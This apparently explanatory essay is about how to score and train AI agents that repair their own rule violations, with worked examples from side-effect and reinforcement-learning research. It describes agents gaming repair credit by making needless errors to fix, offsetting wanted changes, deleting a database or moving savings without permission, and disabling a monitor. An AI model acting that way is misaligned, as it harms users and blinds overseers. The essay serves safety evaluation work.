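The agent that sent the medical record can ask the stranger to delete it and can warn the patient. That may stop the record from spreading, but it can't make the stranger forget what they read. The loss falls by only 10 points, even if the agent reacts immediately and does everything right.

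These numbers can also change which model looks better. In the earlier comparison, model X broke a rule in ten conversations out of a hundred and repaired every violation, while model Z broke it in four and repaired none. If the violations are roaming errors, X loses 10 × 4 = 40 points and Z loses 4 × 12 = 48, so X is slightly better. If they are leaked medical records, X loses 1,100 points and Z loses 480. A good recovery rate can make up for extra violations only when they are the kind an agent can repair.

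In the virtual machine example, suppose V is 10 and the harm, H, consists of 5 points for the killed processes, 5 for the removed folders and 20 for the lost edits. With no repair, the loss is 40. Restarting the processes and recreating the folders would undo 10 of the 30 points of harm and reduce the loss to 30. If stopping prevented another 15 points of damage, the formula already credits the model for stopping, because H is 30 instead of 45. A grader who also raised r because the model stopped would count the same good behaviour twice.

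The formula has no separate term for disclosure. Disclosure raises r if someone uses it to limit the damage, but its honesty should be scored separately.

Evaluators should estimate r most carefully when H is large. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 for the medical record reduces the loss by 20 points, which is five times the total loss from the repaired roaming error. An evaluator who isn't sure whether the stranger deleted the record should therefore use the lower figure.

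Adding up losses also assumes that different kinds of harm can be traded off against one another. With these numbers, one leaked medical record is as bad as 27.5 repaired roaming errors. An evaluator who finds that absurd can change the values, but as long as both cases count toward the same total, some number of repaired roaming errors will still equal one leak.

### Measuring what can still be undone

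The values of r so far are guesses. A more systematic approach comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) judge an action by how many states of the world it makes unreachable.

The simplest version of this idea asks whether the agent can get back to a chosen baseline, such as the state before it acted. The answer is no after breaking one vase and also no after breaking a hundred, so the agent receives the maximum penalty either way. Relative reachability instead considers every state the agent could have reached from the baseline and measures how many it has lost:

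d(s; b) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the basic version, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. Because of the "max", the agent is penalized for states that become harder to reach but not rewarded for those that become easier. A version with discounting also counts the number of steps, so a change that takes a long time to reverse is penalized more than one that can be reversed quickly.

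The wrong line in the roaming case is a small example. Suppose roaming can be on or off, the line may or may not have a charge, and nobody can remove a charge once it exists. For simplicity, suppose the agent could also cause a charge by leaving roaming on. The line then has four possible states.

| State of the wrong line | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Off, no charge (baseline) | 4 | 0 |
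| On, no charge | 4 | 0 |
| On, with a charge | 2 | 0.5 |
| Off, with a charge | 2 | 0.5 |

Turning on roaming for the wrong line incurs no reachability penalty at first, because the agent can still turn it off. A score based on reachability alone would therefore ignore a reversible violation, which is one reason to include V in the formula. The last two rows are also tied, even though the agent has switched roaming off in one and left it on in the other. Relative reachability measures what the agent can still undo, so a grader has to check separately whether the agent has undone it.

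The measure is therefore most useful for setting an upper limit on r. If only a third of the damage to the virtual machines was reversible, no agent could have scored an r above 0.33. For the 15 errors that *SecondChance* proved irreparable, the limit is zero. An agent that reaches the limit has recovered as much as possible, and the grader can note this in the recovery record while still counting the remaining loss in the total.

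Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in gridworlds, which are simulated environments made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere it can still move. The simple penalty failed with every baseline they tried, because both moves made the original state unreachable and so received the same penalty. Relative reachability led the agent to take the longer route, because pushing the box into a corner makes more future states unreachable.

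An exact calculation would compare every pair of states, which isn't feasible for real software. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states and giving more weight to states that people care about. The weights matter a great deal here. Sending a medical record to a stranger may rule out only a few states of an email system, but one of them is the state in which the record is private.

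### When undoing things goes wrong

A penalty for changing the world can also encourage an agent to undo changes that the user wanted. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, which earns 50 points. Suppose the penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. The agent's best strategy is to rescue the vase, collect the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

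In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the discounted version of relative reachability produced this behaviour with the do-nothing baseline. The undiscounted version avoided it because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that action wasn't penalised in the first place.

A scoring rule for recovery can create the same incentive. Suppose a grader awards task credit as soon as the customer's own line has roaming, then awards repair credit at the end if the account matches its original state. An agent could turn on roaming for the right line to earn the task credit, then reset the whole account to earn the repair credit, undoing the right change along with the wrong one.

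As with repair targets, comparing with the starting state goes wrong when other people change things. In a second gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under relative reachability with a starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent anyone from eating it, because eating is irreversible. A phone agent with a similar incentive might reverse a change that the caller had made on the company's website during the conversation.

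Krakovna and colleagues solve both problems with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a wanted change later. The penalty also has to account for later effects, because putting a vase on the belt does no harm until the vase reaches the end.

That solution suits prevention better than recovery. Once the agent has turned on roaming for the wrong line, the next comparison starts from an account that already contains the mistake. The agent then gets no further penalty for leaving the mistake in place and no credit for reversing it. It may even be penalized for the repair if the penalty counts every difference rather than only losses. The baseline removes the incentive to undo unwanted changes as well as wanted ones.

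The agent cannot learn from any baseline which changes the user wanted. A grader who wants to reward repair has to supply that information in the repair target and the list of protected state.

### When the repair succeeds by luck

Suppose an agent deletes a company's database without permission, then discovers that an administrator had set up a nightly backup and restores everything. A second agent confirms that the backup works before touching anything. Both databases end up intact, but setting r to 1 for both agents would treat a reckless act as equal to a careful one.

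The difference lies in what the agent had reason to believe when it acted. Suppose that 30% of comparable companies have a usable backup, that V is 10 and that losing the database is worth 100 points. The reckless agent loses 10 points at a company with a backup and 110 at one without. Averaged over such companies, its loss is:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 110 = 80

The agent that checks first and goes ahead only if it finds a backup loses 10 points at the companies that have one. It leaves the database alone at the others and loses nothing there, so its average loss is 3. Both agents lose 10 points at the company in the example, so a scorer can't tell them apart from that run alone.

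In a simulated environment, an evaluator can test whether an agent relies on luck by running the same task on several copies of the system, some with a backup and some without. The agent has been relying on luck if its repairs succeed only on the copies with a backup. The evaluator should let the agent find out whether a backup exists only by checking, because an agent that learns about the backup from its instructions isn't taking the same risk.

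The fixability labels in *SecondChance* provide part of what an evaluator needs to identify lucky repairs. But a demonstrated fix doesn't mean that the agent has the information to find it, or that it knew about the fix before making the mistake. The evaluator would also need a field recording any evidence the agent had seen, before it acted, that the action could be undone.

Bad luck can also lower a careful agent's score. If the agent confirms that a backup exists, deletes a table as instructed, and then finds that the backup was corrupt, the company suffers a real loss, though the agent may have done little wrong. Deducting the full 100 points would make the score reflect the company's storage more than the agent's conduct.

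The reckless agent still deserves some credit for finding and using the backup, since it could have left the database empty. It is probably fairest to penalize the agent for the risk it took and record separately that it made the repair available to it. A company that has to compensate its customers will also want a third figure for the harm that occurred, which should fully reflect luck.

### Rules that admit no discount

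For some rules, a violation should carry the same penalty whatever the agent does afterwards. A fixed penalty matters when the violation looks repairable, because the formula would otherwise give credit for the repair. Irreversible harm doesn't need this exception, because r is already close to 0 and the formula gives almost no credit.

For example, an agent that turns off a monitoring system for ten minutes and then turns it back on has fully restored the setting. But the evaluator relied on the monitor to find out what the agent did, and the monitor has no record of those ten minutes. The evaluator can't show that nothing happened, so it has no basis for estimating r.

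Recovery may also deserve no credit when the broken rule protects a person's right to decide. If an agent moves a customer's savings to another account without permission and returns them the next morning with interest, the customer gains money. Most customers would still want the bank to treat the transfer as unauthorised, and reducing the penalty because the agent returned the money would imply that borrowing it was partly acceptable.

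OpenAI's hard rules are a reasonable place to look for others. Diao and colleagues go further and never change an error's recorded severity after a repair. They give a reversible impairment half weight and an irreversible one full weight.

An average can hide a violation of these rules even when r is set to 0 in the formula. Suppose that, over 1,000 conversations each, one model disables the monitor once, at a loss of 100 points, and another makes 60 repaired roaming errors, at a loss of 4 points each. The first model loses an average of 0.10 points per conversation and the second loses 0.24, so the first looks more than twice as good even though it disabled its monitor. Evaluators should therefore report such violations as a separate count, and a developer can make a release conditional on that count being zero.

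If a fixed penalty means an agent's result can't get any worse after the first breach, its score gives it no reason to stop. A grader who failed GPT-5.6 Sol's clean-up at the first machine and read no further would give the same result to an agent that stopped after three machines and one that went through thirty. The grader should therefore record each further act separately, and also whether the agent stopped, restored what it could and told the user. These entries can distinguish two failing runs, though both still fail.

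An evaluator can take intent into account without reducing the penalty when an agent repairs the damage. If an agent disabled a monitor by mistyping a command, the evaluator can set a lower V than it would for a deliberate breach, and then keep V fixed whatever happens next.

The developer should name these rules before testing begins, because they will be tempted to shorten the list once a promising model has broken one of them. The list should also be short. Including everything at OpenAI's level 3 would treat adding a few fake users to a test workspace, where anyone can delete them, as strictly as disabling a monitor.

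## What repair credit teaches a model in training

An evaluation score describes what a model did, but it also changes the model's later behaviour if a developer uses it as a reward in reinforcement learning. The developer typically has the model attempt the same task several times, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model to make the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely. If attempts that contain a mistake and a repair score higher than clean ones, training makes both the mistake and the repair more common, even if the model never works out how to exploit the scoring rule.

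### When fixing a mistake pays more than avoiding it

Suppose breaking a rule costs p points and repairing the damage earns c points. An agent that never breaks the rule gets 0 for this part of the score. An agent that breaks it and repairs the damage n times gets:

n × (c − p)

If the penalty p for a mistake is 1 and the credit c for repairing it is 1.5, each round of mistake and repair earns half a point. A roaming agent that switched the wrong line on and off ten times would earn 5 points, which could easily exceed the reward for doing what the customer asked. If c equals p, each round nets zero, so the agent has no reason to avoid a mistake it can repair. The scoring favors avoiding the mistake only if c is smaller than p.

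As with admissions, the relevant penalty is the average over all violations, including those the grader misses. A wrong change often looks ordinary when it happens, while a repair usually comes with an explanation that is easy to spot. If a grader scores each turn separately, penalizes 60% of wrong changes by 1 point and credits every repair with 0.7 points, the agent gains an average of 0.1 points each time it makes a wrong change and then repairs it.

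Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a general remedy for such loops in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state of the world a number, its potential Φ, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the payment for moving from state s to state s′ is:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A model that leaves a state and returns to it gains no points overall, because the gains and losses cancel out. In the roaming case, the potential could be 0 when the other lines are as the customer left them and −1 when the wrong line has roaming on. The wrong change in turn 3 then loses the model 1 point, and restoring the line earns it back, so the total is still zero after ten rounds.

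Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The total is therefore the same as for a check of the final state, but the agent receives it turn by turn, which helps training identify the turn that caused the change. It also shares a final check's weakness of scoring versions A and B equally. A developer who wants A to score higher needs a separate penalty that a repair doesn't cancel. The fixed penalty V in the previous section's formula works, provided it applies to every breach.

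Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that adding potential-based rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward. The proof requires every ending to have the same potential. A developer who uses repair credit breaks that condition on purpose, so that a conversation that ends with a restored account scores higher. The result about loops still holds, but the developer has to choose the potential carefully. If it measures only the distance from the starting account, the agent can gain by undoing wanted changes, which is the offsetting problem again.

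### How ECHO limits repair credit

ECHO, a training method from Diao and colleagues, rewards repairs with credit taken from the penalty for the original error. A judge model reviews each run and sorts the actions that matter into four types. In their example, a customer asks for item A and will pay only by gift card.

| Step | What the agent does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B | New error |
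| 2 | Checks the stock of item B, before the mismatch is visible | Inherited consequence |
| 3 | Keeps using item B after the mismatch is visible | Missed correction |
| 4 | Switches back to item A | Successful correction |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error |

Steps 1, 3 and 5 incur penalties, step 4 earns credit, and step 2 gets neither. The judge uses the full run to trace consequences and confirm repairs, but it assigns responsibility based on what the agent could see at the time. A claimed repair earns credit only if the record shows it worked.

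ECHO then estimates the damage, and a later repair doesn't reduce the estimate. Each task requirement has a weight, and by default the weights are equal and add up to 1. The judge multiplies the weight of a broken requirement by a severity of 0 if the damage is unconfirmed, ½ if it is reversible and 1 if it is irreversible or lasts to the end. Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the wrong item, so ECHO counts that damage once and splits it equally between them.

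The weights of errors and repairs have a fixed part and a part that depends on the damage:

error weight = 0.25 + 0.75 × share of the damage caused

repair weight = 0.25 + 0.75 × share of the damage undone

ECHO halves these weights to get penalties and credits, and applies further limits when a run contains many penalties or credits. It also increases the weight of errors that spread to other requirements, but the following example omits this increase.

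Suppose the roaming task has two equal requirements and the agent breaks one of them reversibly. The damage is ½ × ½ = 0.25, the error weight is 0.4375, and the penalty is 0.219. The agent then repairs the line by unlocking the setting and switching roaming off. Both steps can count as corrections, so the fixed part applies twice, making the repair weight 0.6875 and the credit 0.344. Without a cap, the agent would gain 0.125 points by making the mistake and fixing it in two steps.

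The cap prevents this by limiting the total credit for repairing a self-made error, over however many steps, to a fraction η of that error's penalty. Diao and colleagues set η to 0.5, so the two-step repair earns 0.109 and the agent loses 0.109 overall. ECHO gives full credit only for repairing faults that can be traced in records to an outside source, such as an error already in the account. It gives no credit if the origin is unknown.

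The developer can't safely set η just below 1, because the training objective doesn't always count credits and penalties at face value. It multiplies them by how much more or less likely the action has become since the model produced the run, and then clips the result. In the worst case, a credit counts for 1 + ε times its value and a penalty for only 1 − ε times. For a penalty of 1 and a repair credit of η, the worst case is:

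(1 + ε)η − (1 − ε)

This can't be positive if η ≤ (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + ε). ECHO uses ε = 0.2, so the limit is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67. At η = 0.5, the worst case is a loss of 0.2. At η = 0.8, the credit for the repair still looks smaller than the penalty for the error, but the worst case is a gain of 0.16.

### What ECHO's results and guarantee cover

Diao and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 92 retail and airline tasks. At both sizes, ECHO had the best score among the compared methods on five of six tool-use benchmarks. ECHO raised the larger model's score from 28.9% to 49.2% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 26.4% to 40.6% on τ²-bench, where the next-best method scored 40.2%. The larger model's τ²-bench score was 9.5 points lower when it was trained only on the final reward and 2.8 points lower when the extra penalty applied only to the first error.

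Removing any of ECHO's four main components lowered the scores. The largest drop came from removing the judge's separate assessment of what the agent could see, and the smallest from removing the limits on repair credit. This suggests that create-and-fix behaviour was not a major problem in these tasks, but task scores are a poor way to detect it because a model that makes needless errors and repairs them in time can still pass a check of the final state. A better test would count new errors per run with and without the limits.

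The guarantee behind the cap applies to a fixed run that the judge has classified correctly. Suppose the judge mistakes the agent's own error for an outside fault with probability m. The agent then pays no penalty and gets the full repair credit. If that credit equals the usual penalty of 1, the average result of making and fixing an error is:

m − 0.5(1 − m)

This is positive once m exceeds one third. ECHO makes such mistakes less likely by requiring records of outside faults and by discarding whole categories of judgments when annotated samples don't show an error rate below 10%.

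Another gap remains even with a perfect judge. A model's parameters affect many actions at once, so training it to repair can make it more likely to err. Imagine a parameter that makes an agent readier to change account settings. Raising it increases both wrong changes and reversals. Diao and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the error and the repair each start with a probability of 50%, and the parameter affects the repair H times as strongly as the error. If the error's penalty is D, a training step moves the parameter in proportion to:

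−D/4 + ηDH/8

With η = 0.5, the second term is larger whenever H is above 4. The model then makes more errors, even though each error and its repair together lose points. This is another reason for developers to count new errors throughout training. If errors and repairs rise together, the repair credit is probably doing harm, even with the cap.

### When a final reward punishes repair

Rewarding only the final outcome, with no credit for repairs, could avoid these problems, but it can also discourage repairs. Suppose the roaming agent enables roaming on the wrong line, restores the original setting, and then never gets roaming working on the right line. Because the task failed, training makes every action in the run less likely, including the restoration.

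*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this effect in models that solve problems by running code. The standard method it studies credits every turn according to the final answer. Models tend to retry a tool call after it fails, and in all four models tested, these retries were more common in runs that ended with a wrong answer. A successful retry is therefore often part of a failed run and is penalized for later mistakes.

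The method balances credit and blame across turns, but training can still discourage tool calls overall, whether or not they worked. Suppose one run gives the right answer in two turns, with 50 tokens (pieces of text) of tool calls in each, and another gives a wrong answer in four turns, with 100 tokens in each. Every token in the right run gets a credit of 1.41, and every token in the wrong run gets −0.71. The credit for tool calls then adds up to +141 in the right run and −283 in the wrong one.

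In the paper's main demonstration, a 3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then fell below the accuracy of a model trained without tools, while a shrinking share of its tool calls ran successfully. This fits the explanation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of punished retries from the other ways failed runs lead to blame.

*RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from coding agents. Training on the final outcome alone lowered the rate at which the agent stopped to reconsider its work from 0.180 to 0.110. Something had gone wrong at a rate of about 0.15, so the agent went from reconsidering too often to reconsidering too rarely.

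The remedy in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* raises the credit on all tool calls for a task until their average is no longer negative. It also compares runs with and without tools, and retrains the model on tool calls from correct runs. Together these changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2%. The added credit keeps training from discouraging tool use in general. But within a run, a bad call and the retry that fixed it get the same increase, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer the retry.

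### Paying a correction only for its improvement

SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, was an early method for training self-correction with reinforcement learning. The model answered a maths or coding problem twice, and the second answer earned a bonus if it improved on the first. Such a bonus is risky if it also reinforces the first answer, because the model may learn to start with a bad answer that is easy to improve.

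Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, avoid this by crediting the two attempts differently. Their model writes code to reproduce a picture, sees what the code produces and then revises it. If S₀ is the score of the first attempt and S₁ the score after revision, the credits are:

first attempt: S₁

correction: S₁ − S₀

If one run goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and another from 0.7 to 0.8, the corrections get credit of 0.6 and 0.1, which is fair because the correction in the first run achieved more. The first attempts both get the final score of 0.8. If they got credit for the improvement instead, the poor first attempt would get six times as much as the good one.

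The underlying rewards, S₀ for the first attempt and S₁ − S₀ for the correction, add up to S₁. The S₀ terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, with the picture's score as the potential. A correction that makes the picture worse gets a negative reward, so training discourages the forced corrections that some self-correction methods produce.

The method improved first attempts as well as corrections. On 945 new pictures, 92.7% of the model's first attempts produced a valid image, compared with 88.3% after the same amount of additional ordinary training. On a smaller development set, the share of valid pictures that revision improved rose from 12% to 47% during training. Revision helped poor pictures most often, improving 76% of those with the lowest scores and 23% of those with the highest.

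Both versions that gave the correction the full final score instead of the improvement broke down from step 26 of training. The revised programs became much longer, and most of them failed to run. Tian and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, so other tasks may not show the same instability. But switching between the two rules on the same 8,000 runs turned credit into blame, or blame into credit, for 37% of the corrections.

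The two first attempts tie at 0.8. That is reasonable for a draft that nobody has used, but it is a weakness when scoring specification violations because, for example, a phone line may run up charges before the agent restores it. A developer who used this rule for violations would still need to add a fixed penalty for the breach.

### Charging more for the first error

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for repairs and focuses on where to apply penalties. After each run, the model diagnoses its own errors and quotes the step where each one occurred, and a program checks the quotes. The method sets the penalty for each type of error according to how strongly that type is associated with failure. The diagnosis is neither rewarded nor penalized, which removes one direct incentive to conceal errors.

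The scoring rule multiplies the penalty for the earliest error by 1.5. In a ten-step run with two errors, each with a base penalty of 1, this raises the error score from 0.20 to 0.25, and the first error accounts for 60% of the penalty instead of half. The extra penalty makes sense because agents in Rahman and colleagues' study were far more likely to go wrong after an earlier mistake. It directs training to the decision that may have caused the later errors.

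The total penalty for a run has to be smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure, so that a success with several repaired errors still ranks above a failure. In one household task, the agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It failed three times to heat the tomato, later assumed it was hot, checked, found it cold, and then heated it properly. The run succeeded after 19 steps and received a reward of 10, with penalties totalling 5.52 across its steps. Another run finished the same task in eight steps with no penalty, so it ranks above the repaired run.

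About 89% of the penalties in that run fell on the three failed attempts to heat the tomato, but 10% fell on the check that revealed it was cold. Training therefore slightly discouraged the step that made the recovery possible. If the same thing happened in the roaming case, the agent would learn not to look up an account after changing it, and would miss more of its own mistakes.

On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks that include the tomato example, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 91.0% of tasks. A rival method that started from the same model reached 80.6%, though the rival did better by 2.7 points on much shorter search tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not test the model without the extra penalty on the first error, so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed.

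### Judging the repair separately from the outcome

RIPPLE protects good recoveries from blame but gives them no extra reward. It divides a recovery into the decision to reconsider, the diagnosis and the corrective action, and judges whether each was sound. For the corrective action, it runs tests on the code before and after to see whether the agent fixed something without breaking something else. The result determines whether the corrective action shares the credit or blame for the whole run.

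| Part of the recovery | Run does better than the group | Run does worse than the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Shares the credit | No blame |
| Unsound | No credit | Shares the blame |

On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, RIPPLE raised the base model's success rate from 50.8% to 57.3%, while training on the outcome alone raised it to 54.5%. Xu and colleagues also placed the models in fixed situations partway through a task. When recovery was needed, RIPPLE's model completed every stage of it in 59.6% of cases, compared with 41.6% for outcome-only training. Without the credit rule for the corrective action, the rate fell to 43.5%, so judging what the agent did, and not only what it said about the problem, produced much of the benefit.

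The model also seldom reconsidered when nothing was wrong. In 400 situations without an error, it raised a false alarm 8.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for an agent told to reflect at regular intervals.

RIPPLE gives no separate reward for repairs, so an agent can't increase its reward by creating extra ones. But it doesn't discourage the original mistake, which comes before the recovery begins and is credited according to the outcome of the whole run. If the agent repairs the mistake and the run succeeds, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. A developer who wants the model to avoid violations would have to combine RIPPLE with a penalty for them.

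Better recovery also can't make up for irreversible mistakes. RIPPLE raised the success rate by 20.4 points when the agent had enough evidence to diagnose the problem and could still reverse the damage, but by at most 5.8 points when either condition was missing.

### Teaching recovery by example

Rewards can reinforce a recovery only if the model happens to attempt one. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, found this to be a serious limitation. They looked for "pivotal mistakes" in ALFWorld, meaning actions that lengthen the shortest remaining route to the goal or make the goal unreachable. In 72 failed runs by an 8-billion-parameter model, they returned to the first such mistake and let the model continue under different conditions.

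| What they changed | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| Replaced the mistake with the right action | 59% |
| Left the mistake in place but supplied the right action for the next two turns | 58% |

Recovering promptly was therefore almost as good as avoiding the mistake. This result depends heavily on the setting, because an agent that picks up a tomato instead of an egg can put it down, but it cannot undo sending a medical record to a stranger.

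The model was very unlikely to find these recoveries by itself. An existing training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, made the original mistakes much rarer. But the right action still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal mistake, so a group of eight attempts would usually contain no example of it to reward.

In PivotOPD, a larger model reads each run, identifies where the agent probably went wrong, and names better actions for that turn and the next few. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose the better action at the point of the mistake (prevention) and the recovery actions afterwards (recovery). A 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 73.7% of household tasks when trained with both parts, 72.5% with prevention alone and 64.7% with recovery alone.

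Adding recovery training to prevention made little difference to overall success (73.7% versus 72.5%), but a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to recover from them. When He and colleagues started trained models from the point just after the 72 mistakes, the full method recovered 26.9 percentage points more often than prevention alone. A developer who looked only at overall success would miss most of that difference. Recovery training alone scored low and was a poor substitute for training a model to avoid the mistake.

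Learning from examples also avoids the simplest incentive to make mistakes in order to fix them. The model learns what to do after a mistake but earns no reward for making one. Because the same parameters control how the model acts before and after a mistake, the developer would still need to check that mistakes don't become more common.

### What each rule encourages

The table compares these rules on mistakes that the agent can still repair. Most entries follow from how each rule assigns credit, and experiments have tested only some of them directly.

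| Training rule | Care before acting | Repair | Needless errors | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation fails the run | Strongly encouraged | No incentive | Discouraged until the first violation, then free | Encouraged after the first violation |
| Repair credit larger than the penalty | Discouraged | Strongly encouraged | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| Potential-based credit alone | No incentive if the agent expects to repair the mistake | Encouraged | Neither encouraged nor discouraged | Discouraged |
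| Potential-based credit plus a fixed charge per breach | Encouraged | Encouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| ECHO's capped credit | Encouraged | Encouraged, with a limited reward | Discouraged if the judge is right about their origin | Discouraged by the penalty for missed corrections |
| Final outcome only | Encouraged only if the mistake could make the task fail | Encouraged in successful runs, discouraged in failed ones | No charge if repaired | Can be encouraged, because failed runs punish recovery attempts |
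| Improvement credit for the correction, final score for the first attempt | Little incentive if the agent expects to repair the mistake | Encouraged | No charge if repaired | Discouraged |
| Extra charge on the first error | Strongly encouraged | Encouraged only through the final outcome | Discouraged | Possible, if penalties fall on checks and repairs |
| RIPPLE | Same as for final outcome only | Encouraged, and protected from blame in failed runs | No charge if repaired | Discouraged |
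| PivotOPD | Encouraged by example | Encouraged by example | No direct reward | Discouraged by example |
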